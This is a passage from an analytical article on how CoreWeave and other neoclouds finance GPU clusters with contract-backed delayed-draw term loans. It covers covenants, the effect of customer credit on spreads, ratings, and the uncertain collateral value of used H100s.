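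The reserve has to cover the next three months of interest and one month of principal. In the example, this is about $24 million at the start of the loan. The SPV can hold it in cash or provide a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay.

CoreWeave gets the surplus each month if the SPV isn't in default, has made its scheduled principal payments and has a full reserve. Otherwise the surplus stays in another of the SPV's accounts, where it can help cover missed payments.

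The blocked account in the sixth row is a cash trap. If a breach of a customer contract gives CoreWeave's SPV or the customer the right to end the contract, the surplus builds up in the account until the breach is fixed. A cash sweep would instead use the surplus to repay the loan early.

DDTL 5.0 generally requires the SPV to repay debt with money it receives for lost collateral, a requirement called a sweep. This covers proceeds from equipment sales, insurance payouts for damaged equipment, and compensation for broken contracts. For many sales and insurance payouts, the SPV can keep amounts below $20 million per event and $40 million per year. Sweeps repay the last instalments first, so the loan ends sooner but the next month's payment stays roughly the same.

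Lenders don't regularly sweep ordinary surplus cash to pay down the loan early, so they don't build up much extra protection in good years. In the example, the neocloud would have recovered the full $200 million it invested by the end of the fourth year, with $179 million of debt still to repay. If the customer failed then, the neocloud would lose future income and the remaining value of the chips, but not its original investment.

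### Repaying before the chips wear out

The SPV starts repaying the principal of DDTL 5.0 in the first month after the draw period ends. Each month it pays a set percentage of the amount it had borrowed by the end of that period, and anything left is due on November 15, 2031. Repayment therefore takes about five years, while the agreement's depreciation calculations use a six-year life for the chips.

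If the chips last six years, they will outlast the loan by about a year. If they last only four, the SPV would still owe money on equipment of little use, and the lenders would depend on the customer to keep paying for it. Lenders can accept this when the contract is at least as long as the loan. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility, Expanding Financing Flexibility* (2026) confirms that CoreWeave's earlier contract-backed DDTLs met this condition, but DDTL 5.5 lasts about two years longer than its average contract.

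The monthly instalments also matter more than the final date. Two loans can both mature in 2031 even if one is repaid gradually and the other leaves a large balance due on the last day. The coverage test in DDTL 5.0 excludes any such final lump sum, so a borrower could pass the test every month and still need a new loan to repay the balance.

If the SPV repays the loan ahead of schedule during the first year, it has to compensate the lenders for most of the interest they would have earned over the rest of the loan. In the second year, the charge drops to 2% of the amount repaid, and in the third to 1%. After that, there is no charge. If interest rates for this type of loan fell soon after signing, CoreWeave would have to wait or pay a large charge to refinance at the lower rate.

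### Covenants, guarantees and default

Covenants are a borrower's promises about how it will run its business and finances. The main financial covenant in these loans is a minimum coverage ratio. The minimum is 1.15 for DDTL 4.0 and 1.35 for both DDTL 5.0 (CoreWeave, 2026) and DDTL 5.5 (The Energy Mag, *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*, 2026).

| | DDTL 4.0 | DDTL 5.0 | DDTL 5.5 |
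|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or closed in 2026 | March | May | August |
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers | Reportedly Meta | Two customer contracts | A varied group, on contracts averaging three years |
| Maturity | March 2032 | November 2031 | About five years |
| Minimum coverage | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| CoreWeave's guarantee | Only for specified "bad acts" | The loan | The loan |

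Lenders ask less of CoreWeave when its customer is stronger. The example's coverage of 1.26 would pass the test in DDTL 4.0 and fail the other two. To reach 1.35, the neocloud would have to borrow about $749 million instead of $800 million. Nishball and colleagues report that banks want at least 1.3 on loans with a backstop from Nvidia, which would allow a loan of about $778 million.

The test under DDTL 5.0 covers the last three months and counts cash received rather than amounts billed, so the SPV could fail it if a customer pays in full but very late. CoreWeave can fix a failure by contributing money that counts as the SPV's income. This helps the lenders if the problem is temporary, but it can also hide a lasting problem for a while.

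The guarantees differ more than the ratios. Under DDTL 5.0 and 5.5, lenders can demand repayment from CoreWeave if the SPV can't pay. DDTL 4.0 gives them this right only after certain kinds of misconduct, which in such loans usually include fraud or misusing the SPV's money. If Meta simply stopped paying, the lenders would have to rely on the contract and the chips.

But a full guarantee depends on the guarantor's ability to pay. CoreWeave has guaranteed several loans that all depend on demand for AI computing. If demand collapsed, lenders to different SPVs might all seek payment from CoreWeave at the same time, just when it was least able to pay. The guarantee is more useful against a problem at one site or with one customer.

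Missing a payment is the most obvious event of default. CoreWeave lists several others for DDTL 4.0, including broken covenants, defaults on certain other debts, a change of control, bankruptcy, and certain setbacks to important contracts. Because of the last of these, lenders can act before the borrower misses a payment, for example if a customer contract is about to end.

Under DDTL 5.0, the interest rate on overdue amounts rises by two percentage points during a default. Lenders who together hold more than half of the loan can waive the default, and they may prefer to if the cluster is still earning money. The SPV must send lenders a construction report and a list of its payments every month, an operating report every quarter, and prompt notice of any breach that could end a customer contract.

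### What a six-month delay does

The damage from a delay depends a lot on whether the SPV has already drawn the loan. If the chips arrive late or the building has no power, the draw conditions should keep the SPV from drawing most of the money. In the invented example, a six-month wait would cost the SPV about $2 million in fees on the undrawn $800 million. But a delay that long would have outlasted the draw period of DDTL 5.0, so CoreWeave would have needed an extension or another source of money.

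A delay after the draw is much worse. Suppose the SPV has borrowed the full $800 million and has to start repaying, but the cluster fails the customer's tests and the customer's first payment comes six months late. Loan payments average $15.8 million a month over the year and running the cluster costs another $5 million a month, so the SPV's $24 million reserve lasts only about five weeks.

By the end of the sixth month, the neocloud has to find another $101 million, half its original investment. The customer then starts paying, but the SPV needs nearly all of its surplus from the next six months to refill the reserve. Coverage for the first year is (150 − 60) ÷ 190, or 0.47.

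The cluster could still pay for itself. Over the five years, the SPV would have $1.05 billion after operating costs, compared with $950 million of loan payments, but it wouldn't have enough money when the first payments were due. A neocloud that had guaranteed the loan would have to cover the gap. With a limited guarantee like the one for DDTL 4.0, the neocloud could let the SPV default, but it would probably lose its $200 million.

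The lenders might do better by waiting. These loans can be changed after signing. The lenders to the OpenAI project agreed to CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) on December 31, 2025, five months after that loan closed. In the example, the lenders could move every payment back by six months and add the missed interest to the debt. The SPV would then owe $824 million and pay about $196 million a year, and coverage would fall from 1.26 to 1.23. The neocloud would still have to pay $30 million to run the cluster until the customer started paying.

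This only works if the customer's five-year contract term begins when it accepts the cluster. If the contract has a fixed end date, the customer could leave six months before the loan is repaid.

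## Why the customer's credit sets the interest rate

GPU lenders care most about whether the borrower's customer can keep paying for five years. In March 2026, CoreWeave borrowed at 2.25 percentage points over SOFR to buy GPUs for a customer with a strong credit rating, reportedly Meta. Seven weeks later, it borrowed at 4.50 points over SOFR to buy similar GPUs for two customers without investment-grade ratings.

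### CoreWeave's loans since 2023

Most of the figures in this table come from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its first-quarter filing (CoreWeave, 2026), and its announcements. "Full term" means the customer contracts last at least as long as the loan. The effective rate is the yearly cost of the loan, including fees and any discount.

| Loan | Date | Size | Customers | Contract length | Rating | Points over SOFR | Effective rate |
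|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | $2.3 billion | Investment grade | Full term | – | About 6 to 9 (estimate) | 15% |
| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | $7.6 billion | – | Full term | – | – | 11% |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI | Full term | – | 4.00 | 9% |
| DDTL 2.1 | September 2025 | $3.0 billion | – | Full term | – | 4.25 | 9% |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Reportedly Meta | Full term | A3 / A (low) | 2.25 | 7% |
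| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two, below investment grade | Full term | Ba2 / BB+ | 4.50 | – |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | A varied group | Three years on average | Ba2 / BB+ | 5.50 | – |

The spread of 2.25 points applies to about $4.5 billion of DDTL 4.0. The other $4.0 billion has a fixed rate, set at 2.00 points over US Treasury yields. CoreWeave put that fixed rate at about 5.9% when the deal closed.

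Wing VC estimated the 2023 spread from a reported total borrowing cost of 11% to 14%, when SOFR was about 5.3%. The 15% effective rate in CoreWeave's accounts suggests that the actual cost was closer to the top of that range. Wing VC calculates that borrowing $8.5 billion at the 2026 spread instead of the 2023 one saves roughly $550 million a year, using the top of the range. Using the bottom, the saving is about $320 million.

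The customer's credit can't explain that saving, because the 2023 loan also relied on an investment-grade customer. In 2023 lenders charged a high rate because such loans were new. By 2026 they had seen several of them, banks and insurers were competing with the private credit funds, and rating agencies had begun to grade the debt. A neocloud with a strong customer gets a low rate only if lenders also trust the structure that passes the customer's payments to them.

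The 2026 loans are better evidence of the customer's effect on interest rates because they closed within five months of each other. Fees also seem to be lower when the customer has stronger credit. CoreWeave recorded $82 million of discount and issuance costs on DDTL 3.0, or 3.2% of the loan, and $142 million of financing costs on DDTL 4.0, or 1.7%.

### What pledging the chips saves

CoreWeave sold $2.0 billion of unsecured notes at 9.25% in May 2025 and $1.75 billion at 9.00% that July. If lenders valued the chips highly, CoreWeave should have been able to borrow against them at much lower rates.

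CoreWeave's DDTL 3.0 loan and its unsecured 9.00% notes both date from July 2025, and their effective rates are 9% and 10% respectively. The GPUs, the OpenAI contract and a full guarantee from CoreWeave therefore lowered the loan's rate by only about one percentage point, give or take some rounding. The two older loans, at 15% and 11%, cost more than the unsecured notes, although SOFR was higher when CoreWeave signed them.

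With Meta as the customer, the saving was much larger. Two weeks after closing DDTL 4.0, CoreWeave sold more unsecured notes at 9.75%, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.75 Billion Notes Offerings* (2026). The interest rate on the fixed-rate part of DDTL 4.0 was 3.85 percentage points lower, even though the lenders had no general guarantee from CoreWeave. Wing VC thinks the SPV structure is worth several hundred basis points, but that seems true only when the SPV holds a very good contract.

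Nishball and colleagues compare DDTL 4.0 with Meta's five-year bonds, which yielded about 5.0%. Lenders to DDTL 4.0 earned about 90 basis points more for relying on Meta's payments through CoreWeave. They interpret this premium as compensation for CoreWeave's execution risk, the chance that it fails to build and run the cluster properly. Some of it probably also compensates lenders for holding an unusual loan that is harder to sell than a Meta bond. The premium is small next to the gap of about 400 basis points between DDTL 4.0 and CoreWeave's unsecured debt.

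DDTL 5.5 is at the other extreme, with a rate of 9.52% when SOFR is 4.02%. CoreWeave's June 2026 dollar notes pay 9.625%, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on €2 Billion Euro Notes and $1.25 Billion Notes* (2026). The Energy Mag reports that the arrangers discussed selling DDTL 5.5 at 97 cents on the dollar. If they sold it at that price, the discount would add about a percentage point a year, and the secured loan would cost more than the June notes. The collateral clearly didn't lower the rate much, though it may have lowered it somewhat, because yields on the notes may have risen by August.

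Each good contract that CoreWeave pledges to get cheap secured debt also weakens the claims of its other creditors. When an SPV holds the Meta contract, for example, the holders of unsecured notes can count only on the cash from that contract that the SPV releases after paying its own lenders. Part of the gap between secured and unsecured rates may therefore come from the unsecured debt getting riskier.

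### Nebius and Lambda

If the customer matters most, different neoclouds with similar customers should pay similar rates. So far they do.

Nebius borrowed $775 million in July 2026 at 2.50 percentage points over SOFR, repayable by October 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*). This was the company's first secured loan, so it had no long record of repaying such debt, but it had GPUs already in place and a contract with an investment-grade customer, which Wing VC identifies as Microsoft.

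Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026) describes two loans that Lambda closed soon afterwards. The first, in August, was for $926 million at 3.00 percentage points over SOFR. Lenders paid 99.5 cents on the dollar, and Moody's rated the loan Baa2. It relied on one investment-grade customer.

The second closed on October 1, for $1.008 billion at a fixed 6.78%, and will fund three deployments for two investment-grade customers. Moody's rated it Baa1, one step higher than the August loan, and Morningstar DBRS rated it A (low). Lambda marketed it to insurers and other fixed-income investors. Lambda can draw money only as each cluster goes into service, so these lenders take less construction risk than those behind DDTL 5.0, who can fund chips before the customer accepts them.

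When the customer is investment-grade, the three neoclouds' floating-rate loans have spreads of 2.25, 2.50 and 3.00 percentage points, a range of 0.75. Spreads on CoreWeave's 2026 loans run from 2.25 to 5.50, a range of 3.25. Spreads therefore varied far more with the customer and the contract than with the neocloud.

The neocloud still affects the rate somewhat. Lambda's 6.78% is almost a percentage point above the 5.9% on the fixed part of DDTL 4.0, although Morningstar DBRS gave the two loans the same rating. The gap may reflect a rise in Treasury yields between March and October, but lenders may also trust Lambda less than CoreWeave to run a large cluster.

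### How a loan can have a better rating than its borrower

Moody's rates CoreWeave itself B1, well into junk territory, according to tscsw's *Sell-Side Has CRWV Wrong*. Moody's rated DDTL 4.0 A3, seven steps higher.

This is possible because an agency can rate a particular debt separately from the company behind it. The customer whose contract backs DDTL 4.0 pays the SPV, which should stay out of any CoreWeave bankruptcy. The lenders could therefore still be repaid if CoreWeave became insolvent, as long as someone kept the cluster running.

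The customer's credit usually limits the rating, because the SPV has no other large source of income and can hardly be safer than the company paying it. Wing VC concludes that in DDTL 4.0 Moody's was "effectively rating the counterparty, not the chips". This is also why lenders could do without a general guarantee. A guarantee from a B1-rated company adds very little to a loan that Meta's payments already cover, though it is useful when the customers also have weak credit.

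The agencies differ in what they measure. A Moody's rating reflects expected loss, which combines the chance of default with the share of the money that lenders would then lose. Morningstar DBRS and Fitch focus more on the chance of default. KBRA, another US agency, considers both, but gives the chance of default more weight in ratings at the top of its scale.

Suppose two GPU-backed loans each have a 5% chance of default. After a default, the first lender would lose 20% of its money and the second 60%. The expected losses are 1% and 3%, so Moody's should rate the first loan higher, while an agency that looked only at the chance of default would rate them equally. Good collateral should therefore help a loan more at Moody's than at Fitch or Morningstar DBRS.

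So far, GPUs don't seem to have that effect. Moody's rated DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5 one step below Fitch, and Lambda's October loan one step below Morningstar DBRS. On DDTL 4.0, Moody's and Morningstar DBRS agreed. A reader commenting on Friedman's *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* guessed that Moody's had applied "extreme haircuts" to the value of the GPUs, but admitted this was speculation. The agencies may have disagreed about the customers instead, but the pattern is what one would expect if Moody's thought lenders would recover little from used chips.

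A loan that crosses from junk into investment grade can attract many more lenders, especially insurers, so a small improvement in the customer's credit could lower the rate by a lot.

### Is the customer really the cause?

Friedman calls the 225 basis points between DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0 the cleanest signal so far of what the customer's credit is worth. The loans closed 48 days apart, with the same company behind them, the same two lead banks and similar chips. They also differ in several ways besides the customer:

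| | DDTL 4.0 | DDTL 5.0 | Likely effect on DDTL 5.0's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee from CoreWeave | Only for misconduct | Full | Lower |
| Minimum coverage | 1.15 | 1.35 | Lower |
| Time to maturity | About 6 years | About 5.5 years | Slightly lower |
| How banks sold it | Privately | To a wide group of investors, who can trade it | Unclear |
| Rating | Investment grade | Junk | Higher |

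The first three differences should have given DDTL 5.0 a smaller spread over SOFR, but its spread was twice as large. Friedman argues that this strengthens the case that the customer's credit sets the interest rate, which seems right.

Friedman also concedes that some of the gap comes from the different investors and from the rating category. But the rating was low largely because of the customers, so that part of the gap is still a cost of having customers with weak credit. The way the banks sold the loan is harder to dismiss, because funds that buy junk-rated loans can choose among many other borrowers, and the loan had to offer a spread competitive with what those borrowers were paying.

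Spreads are also a rough measure. According to CoreWeave, the spread on DDTL 5.0 fell by half a point while banks were marketing it. The Energy Mag reports that banks first offered DDTL 5.5 at a spread of 4.25 to 4.5 points and ended at 5.50. CoreWeave described both deals as "meaningfully oversubscribed", but strong demand at the final price doesn't mean investors liked the original one. If a spread can move by half a point or a full point in a few weeks of negotiation, a 2.25-point gap is probably real, but the one-point gap between DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5 could be partly luck or timing.

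The usual explanation for that smaller gap is that the contracts behind DDTL 5.5 are shorter, so lenders depend partly on renewals. The opening offer suggests that the banks hoped investors would ignore this. The agencies gave both loans the same ratings, so they either worried less than investors did or thought a more varied group of customers made up for the shorter contracts. According to The Energy Mag, Bloomberg had reported that the group included Anthropic and the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

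DDTL 3.0 is harder to explain by the customer's credit. CoreWeave paid 4.00 points over SOFR on that loan in July 2025, borrowing against an OpenAI contract, and 4.50 points ten months later for the two customers behind DDTL 5.0. OpenAI was also a young company without the credit of Meta or Microsoft. The market had supposedly become more comfortable with GPU debt by the time of DDTL 5.0, so the rate over SOFR should have fallen. Perhaps lenders trusted OpenAI more than the later customers, or the banks that bought DDTL 3.0 were less demanding than the funds that bought DDTL 5.0.

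Comparing these loans shows how much the customer affects the interest rate, but not how much the chips do, because all the loans financed similar Nvidia hardware. Every spread therefore includes whatever lenders charge for the risk that the chips become obsolete. Measuring that charge would require comparing loans with the same customer but very different equipment. The chips probably matter very little when Meta is paying and considerably more when the customer might fail or leave.

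Friedman lists results that would count against the theory, such as a loan for customers below investment grade at a spread well under 3.50 points. Another is an investment-grade rating for a loan that relies on many medium-sized contracts instead of one excellent customer. DDTL 5.5 came closest to testing the second, and its ratings stayed at Ba2 and BB+. But its contracts were also short, so a varied group of customers with five-year contracts might do better.

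### What a weak customer costs

Suppose the customer in the earlier example is weaker, and the SPV has to pay 9.25% instead of 6%. This is the rate on CoreWeave's May 2025 notes, and it falls between the current rates on DDTL 5.0 and DDTL 5.5. The SPV still borrows $800 million for five years and has $240 million a year to cover its payments, which are now:

800 × 0.0925 ÷ (1 − 1.0925⁻⁵) ≈ $207 million

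The last column of the table shows a rate of 12.5%, roughly what a small neocloud might pay. Wing VC reports that small neoclouds without an investment-grade contract receive quotes of 8 to 9 percentage points over SOFR, or about 12% to 13% in total.

| | 6% | 9.25% | 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual payment | $190 million | $207 million | $225 million |
| Coverage | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| Fall in revenue before the SPV runs short | 17% | 11% | 5% |
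| Left for the neocloud over five years | $250 million | $165 million | $77 million |

At 9.25% interest, the neocloud gets back less than the $200 million it put in, unless the chips keep earning money after the loan ends. In Nishball and colleagues' model, raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% similarly cuts the neocloud's pretax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

The higher rate also reduces how much the neocloud can borrow. Coverage of 1.16 would barely pass the test in DDTL 4.0, but lenders have wanted 1.35 when the customer is weaker. To reach 1.35 at 9.25%, the SPV could borrow only about $687 million, and the neocloud would have to put in $313 million instead of $200 million. It would get back about $311 million over five years, so it would earn nothing. It would also probably have to guarantee the loan.

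The neocloud can make up for this by charging more. With the smaller loan, it would need about $316 million a year from the customer instead of $300 million to earn the original 8% return. That 5% increase is modest when computing is scarce. CoreWeave (2026) expects the shorter contracts behind DDTL 5.5 to bring higher prices and margins, which may be why it accepted such an expensive loan. At a 12.5% interest rate, with the same coverage test, the price increase would have to be about 10%.

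Small neoclouds may also have trouble finding the cash to start. In Wing VC's example, a neocloud rents out a cluster of 1,024 GPUs at $3.25 per GPU per hour for four years. The contract would be worth about $117 million, but the neocloud would need roughly $30 million for a down payment of 25% to 30% before it received any revenue. CoreWeave's customers, by contrast, often pay large deposits.

Friedman worries that this keeps small neoclouds from growing. Expensive debt thins their margins, so they can't cut prices to win the investment-grade customers whose contracts would lower their interest rates. Nebius and Lambda show that a neocloud much smaller than CoreWeave can escape this problem, and that one good contract may be enough. But a hyperscaler has little reason to give a large contract to a company that has never run a large cluster. Without such a contract, a neocloud has to pay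 the higher rate or find a stronger company, such as Nvidia, to back its revenue.

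## What the chips are worth as collateral

If a customer stops paying, or leaves when its contract ends, the lenders have to recover their money from the chips. How much they recover depends on how the chips are sold or rented. A buyer might pay one price for a running cluster and a much lower one for servers that have been unplugged and shipped. The owner can also rent the cluster to another customer. The amount recovered can differ from the chips' book value, which is their value in the owner's accounts after depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life.

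In the earlier example, a neocloud borrows $800 million for a $1 billion cluster and still owes $348 million after three years. At that point the cluster might be worth:

| Kind of value | Amount |
|---|---|
| Book value, with a six-year life | $500 million |
| Price as a running cluster | $500 million to $700 million |
| Price of the servers after removal | $300 million to $500 million |
| Income from renting it again, after running costs | $240 million a year if the rent holds, $90 million if it halves |

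Wing VC estimates that two- to three-year-old hardware is worth 50% to 70% of its original price if it keeps running, and "plausibly" 30% to 50% in a distressed sale.

A sale has to raise about 35% of the original cost to cover the debt. A running cluster should easily sell for that much, but the removed servers might not. The lenders would lose $48 million at the bottom of the range, plus the cost of removal and testing. The original cost of $1 billion also includes installation, which a buyer of used servers has no reason to pay for.

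### Book value

*Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports that CoreWeave depreciates its servers over six years, and that Nebius moved from four years to five in January 2026. For every $1 billion of equipment, this change cut Nebius's yearly depreciation charge from $250 million to $200 million. It raised Nebius's reported profit but didn't affect its cash flow before tax.

Hyperscalers don't agree on how long servers last either. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years the same month. A hyperscaler that overestimates the life of its servers will report lower profits later, but its bondholders don't depend on the chips the way a GPU lender does.

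This table compares the example loan with the book value of the cluster under different assumptions, in millions of dollars:

| End of year | Loan balance | Six-year life | Five-year life | Four-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 658 | 833 | 800 | 750 | 667 |
| 2 | 508 | 667 | 600 | 500 | 333 |
| 3 | 348 | 500 | 400 | 250 | 0 |
| 4 | 179 | 333 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

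If the chips are depreciated over six years, as CoreWeave does, their book value always exceeds the debt. Over four years, the period Nebius used until January, it falls slightly below the debt by the end of the second year. These book values are not prices that anyone has offered. Used computer equipment often loses value fastest at the start, when the loan balance is highest, and straight-line depreciation doesn't reflect that.

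### Selling a running cluster or a pile of servers

A running cluster is worth more than its parts because a buyer can start charging customers immediately. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) argues that this value depends heavily on the people who run the cluster.

Meta recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. GPU failures caused 148 of them and memory failures another 72, which McNulty converts to a failure rate of about 9% a year. At the hardware prices implied by CoreWeave's 2023 loan, the example cluster would contain roughly 23,000 to 33,000 GPUs and have six to eight failures a day.

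Some faults are also hard to notice. A GPU with silent data corruption produces wrong answers without crashing, and can ruin several days of training. Operators learn which racks run hot in summer and which cooling loops are unreliable, but according to McNulty they don't write this down. If the neocloud collapses and its engineers leave, a buyer could get considerably less useful computing from the same machines.

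Under a $5 billion debt deal from June 2025, xAI's lenders can take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster if the company defaults, and rent it out until they have recovered their money. McNulty questions whether they would want to take it over.

If nobody will take over the cluster where it stands, the lenders have to sell the hardware. Each server usually holds eight GPUs, along with processors, memory and networking, and the neocloud had arranged the servers for one particular building. A buyer would need to test them and find a site with suitable power and cooling.

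There is very little evidence of what buyers pay for used data center GPUs. The broadest public record of sales that Wing VC found covers 10,911 units over three years, sold for $26.3 million in total, or about 0.3% of the size of DDTL 4.0. The record doesn't include private sales, so the real market is larger.

The average price in that record is about $2,400, while the H100s behind CoreWeave's 2023 loan cost at least $30,000 each with their servers. Most of the sales were probably of much older or simpler chips, so this small record may be a poor guide to the price of a used H100.

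Lenders who seized the example cluster would have two or three times as many GPUs to sell as the record contains. They would probably have to accept lower prices to sell them quickly. If the customer had failed because demand for computing was weak, other lenders might be selling at the same time.

Lenders have much more information for valuing cars and aircraft than for valuing GPUs. Manheim, a used-car auction company whose prices lenders rely on, handles more than 5 million transactions a year. Aircraft have certified appraisers, standardized maintenance logs and a secondary market that dates to the 1970s. Even Nvidia excluded its own chips when it guaranteed the residual value of data centers for OpenAI.

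### What H100s rent for

Rental prices are easier to find, but they have fluctuated widely. According to Wing VC, an H100 rented for about $8 an hour in early 2024, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The March price was 38% above the October low but still more than 70% below the early 2024 price.

The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a composite of H100 spot prices, which are prices for renting immediately rather than under a long contract. Feeley reports that the composite fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. If it also ended near $1.70, it must have started at around $4, half of Wing VC's early 2024 figure. The two sources probably count different kinds of rental. A lender would get quite different estimates of the price decline from them.

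The recovery may not have lasted. Feeley wrote in late October 2026 that a sustained recovery in H100 rents would restore the collateral's value, but saw no sign of one.

Suppose the customer in the example leaves after three years. The SPV still owes about $190 million a year for two more years, and running the cluster costs $60 million a year. The SPV therefore needs $250 million a year from new customers, or about 83% of the $300 million a year that the first customer paid.

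Suppose the first customer paid $3.25 per GPU per hour, the price in Wing VC's example of a small neocloud. The SPV would need $2.71, or 83% of that, from the next customer. Actual rents were lower, at 72% of $3.25 in March 2026 and 52% in October 2025.

| New rent as a share of the old | Cash after running costs | Coverage | Time to repay $348 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $240 million a year | 1.26 | 1.6 years |
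| 83% | $190 million a year | 1.00 | 2 years |
| 72% | $157 million a year | 0.83 | 2.5 years |
| 52% | $97 million a year | 0.51 | 4.2 years |
| 43% | $69 million a year | 0.36 | 6.2 years |

In the 43% row, rents fall as much as the SemiAnalysis composite did. The last column assumes the lenders agree to wait, keep charging 6% interest and take all the cash left after running costs.

At the March 2026 price, the loan would default on its original terms, but lenders would be repaid in full if they waited another six months. At the October 2025 price, they would need the chips to keep earning the same rent until they were more than seven years old. Lenders can therefore recover their money after a moderate fall in rents if the chips last, but a fall by half would put them at serious risk of loss even if the chips lasted the six years CoreWeave assumes.

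The 83% figure also holds only if a new customer starts paying the day the old one leaves. If the cluster sits empty for three months and running costs don't fall, the SPV has to cover two years of costs and loan payments with 21 months of income, and would need 95% of the original rent to do so.

Feeley argues that GPUs lose value faster than the loans against them are repaid. In Feeley's example, lenders finance 70% of a $1 billion cluster, and its resale value falls in line with rents to about $430 million after two years. Feeley compares that value with the original $700 million debt. But on the example's five-year repayment schedule, the neocloud would by then owe about $444 million, which the collateral would almost cover. A loan with slower repayments would leave a much larger shortfall.

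### Do chips last three years or six?

Jim Chanos, a short seller who bet against Enron, and Michael Burry, who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argue that AI chips have a true economic life of two to three years. Chips that still work can lose their economic value because newer ones do more work per unit of electricity, and customers may no longer pay enough to make the old ones worth running.

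The rating agencies treat this as a serious risk. According to KBRA (2026), the central credit question is whether customers would keep using the chips at an attractive price after the first contract. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* warns that a cluster can lose economic relevance much faster than it physically wears out, because of better chips, newer software or a change in what the industry treats as standard.

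The case for a longer chip life rests mainly on inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests. Training a leading model usually takes huge numbers of the newest chips working together. Many inference jobs are smaller, and customers can move them to older hardware if the price is low enough. BCLP accepts that older chips may still serve inference, fine-tuning and ordinary business work, but only if their price, utilization and power efficiency make them economical.

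H100 rents rose 38% in five months, which is some evidence that the chip, announced by Nvidia in 2022, is not near the end of its useful life. But a shortage can make almost any working chip valuable for a while, and older chips would probably be the first to sit idle in a glut.

In November 2025, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s early, at a price within 5% of the original. That would easily pass the example's 83% test. The renewal came when spot rents were near their low, so a spot index may be a poor guide to what an established customer will pay to avoid moving. But CoreWeave chose which renewal to talk about, and one good result doesn't show what happens to the average contract.

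Part of the disagreement is about what "economic life" means. In the example, running the cluster costs $60 million a year, so switching it off makes sense only if the rent falls below 20% of its original level.

The threshold is higher if the neocloud is short of power and could install new chips in the same space. A new cluster with the same costs and revenue as the first would leave the neocloud $50 million a year after loan payments. Keeping the old cluster is more profitable as long as it brings in more than $110 million a year, or 37% of its original rent. If the neocloud has guaranteed the old debt, it owes that money either way, so the debt doesn't affect the comparison.

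If rents fell to between 37% and 83% of their original level, the neocloud would keep using the chips but couldn't repay the loan on time. Chanos and Burry could therefore be right that lenders have too little protection even if they are wrong about how soon chips stop being useful. Evidence that five-year-old GPUs are still busy wouldn't show that lenders are adequately protected.

The most useful data would cover whole groups of expiring contracts, including renewal prices, how many customers left, and how long their chips then sat idle. Wing VC expects contracts signed in 2023 and 2024 to start expiring in 2027. If most of the H100 clusters under those contracts re-let at more than about 80% of their original rents, the case for a three-year useful life would look weak. If they typically re-let at half, many five-year loans backed by three-year contracts would look like a mistake.

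Lenders would also need sale prices by model, age and condition, because they can't infer what they would recover in an operator's bankruptcy from what a chip earns when it is run well.

### A five-year loan on three-year contracts

Re-leasing is a real risk in CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5 loan of August 2026, because its customer contracts average only about three years. According to The Energy Mag, CoreWeave can borrow up to $2.6 billion through December, and the loan matures on September 1, 2031. If the contracts start around the end of 2026, the average one will expire almost two years before the loan does.

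If DDTL 5.5 amortizes like the example loan, CoreWeave will still owe more than $1.1 billion after three years. CoreWeave might also need new customers for some of the chips well before 2029, because a few long contracts could be offsetting several short ones in the average.

The agreement lets CoreWeave renew the contracts or rent the capacity to other customers, if it meets certain criteria. CoreWeave presents this as evidence that lenders are confident in the long-term value of Nvidia GPUs. The structure also lets CoreWeave serve ordinary companies, which tend to prefer shorter commitments.

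Global Data Center Hub (2026) says in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* that there is no public information on which GPU generations qualify as collateral, who values them when the contracts end, or what lenders can do if no new customer appears. However, Wing VC found the credit agreement on file and searched it.

A word search of the agreement found dozens of uses of "GPU" but none of "appraisal", "residual value", "loan-to-value", "borrowing base" or "remarketing". This suggests that the agreement has no regular process for checking what the chips would sell for, though the search could have missed a rule that uses different words.

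The agreement defines a "GPU Depreciated Amount", and CoreWeave's agreement for DDTL 5.0 includes a schedule of GPU depreciation. Such a schedule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but the scheduled figure would stay the same even if the market price of used H100s fell by half.

DDTL 5.5 carries an interest rate one percentage point higher than DDTL 5.0, and Global Data Center Hub calls this difference the "first observable price for GPU residual value". On the example loan, an extra point would earn the lender about $25 million over five years, or 7% of the balance after year three. That would cover the expected loss from a roughly one-in-five chance of losing a third of that balance.

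If the lenders reasoned this way, they expect the contracts to be renewed without much trouble. The estimate is very rough, because differences in customers and timing may also explain part of the gap. CoreWeave guarantees both loans, so the lenders may be giving more weight to the company's prospects than to the value of used chips.

The guarantee would help least if rents fell everywhere. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had only $2.24 billion of unrestricted cash against $25.15 billion of debt, according to The Energy Mag.

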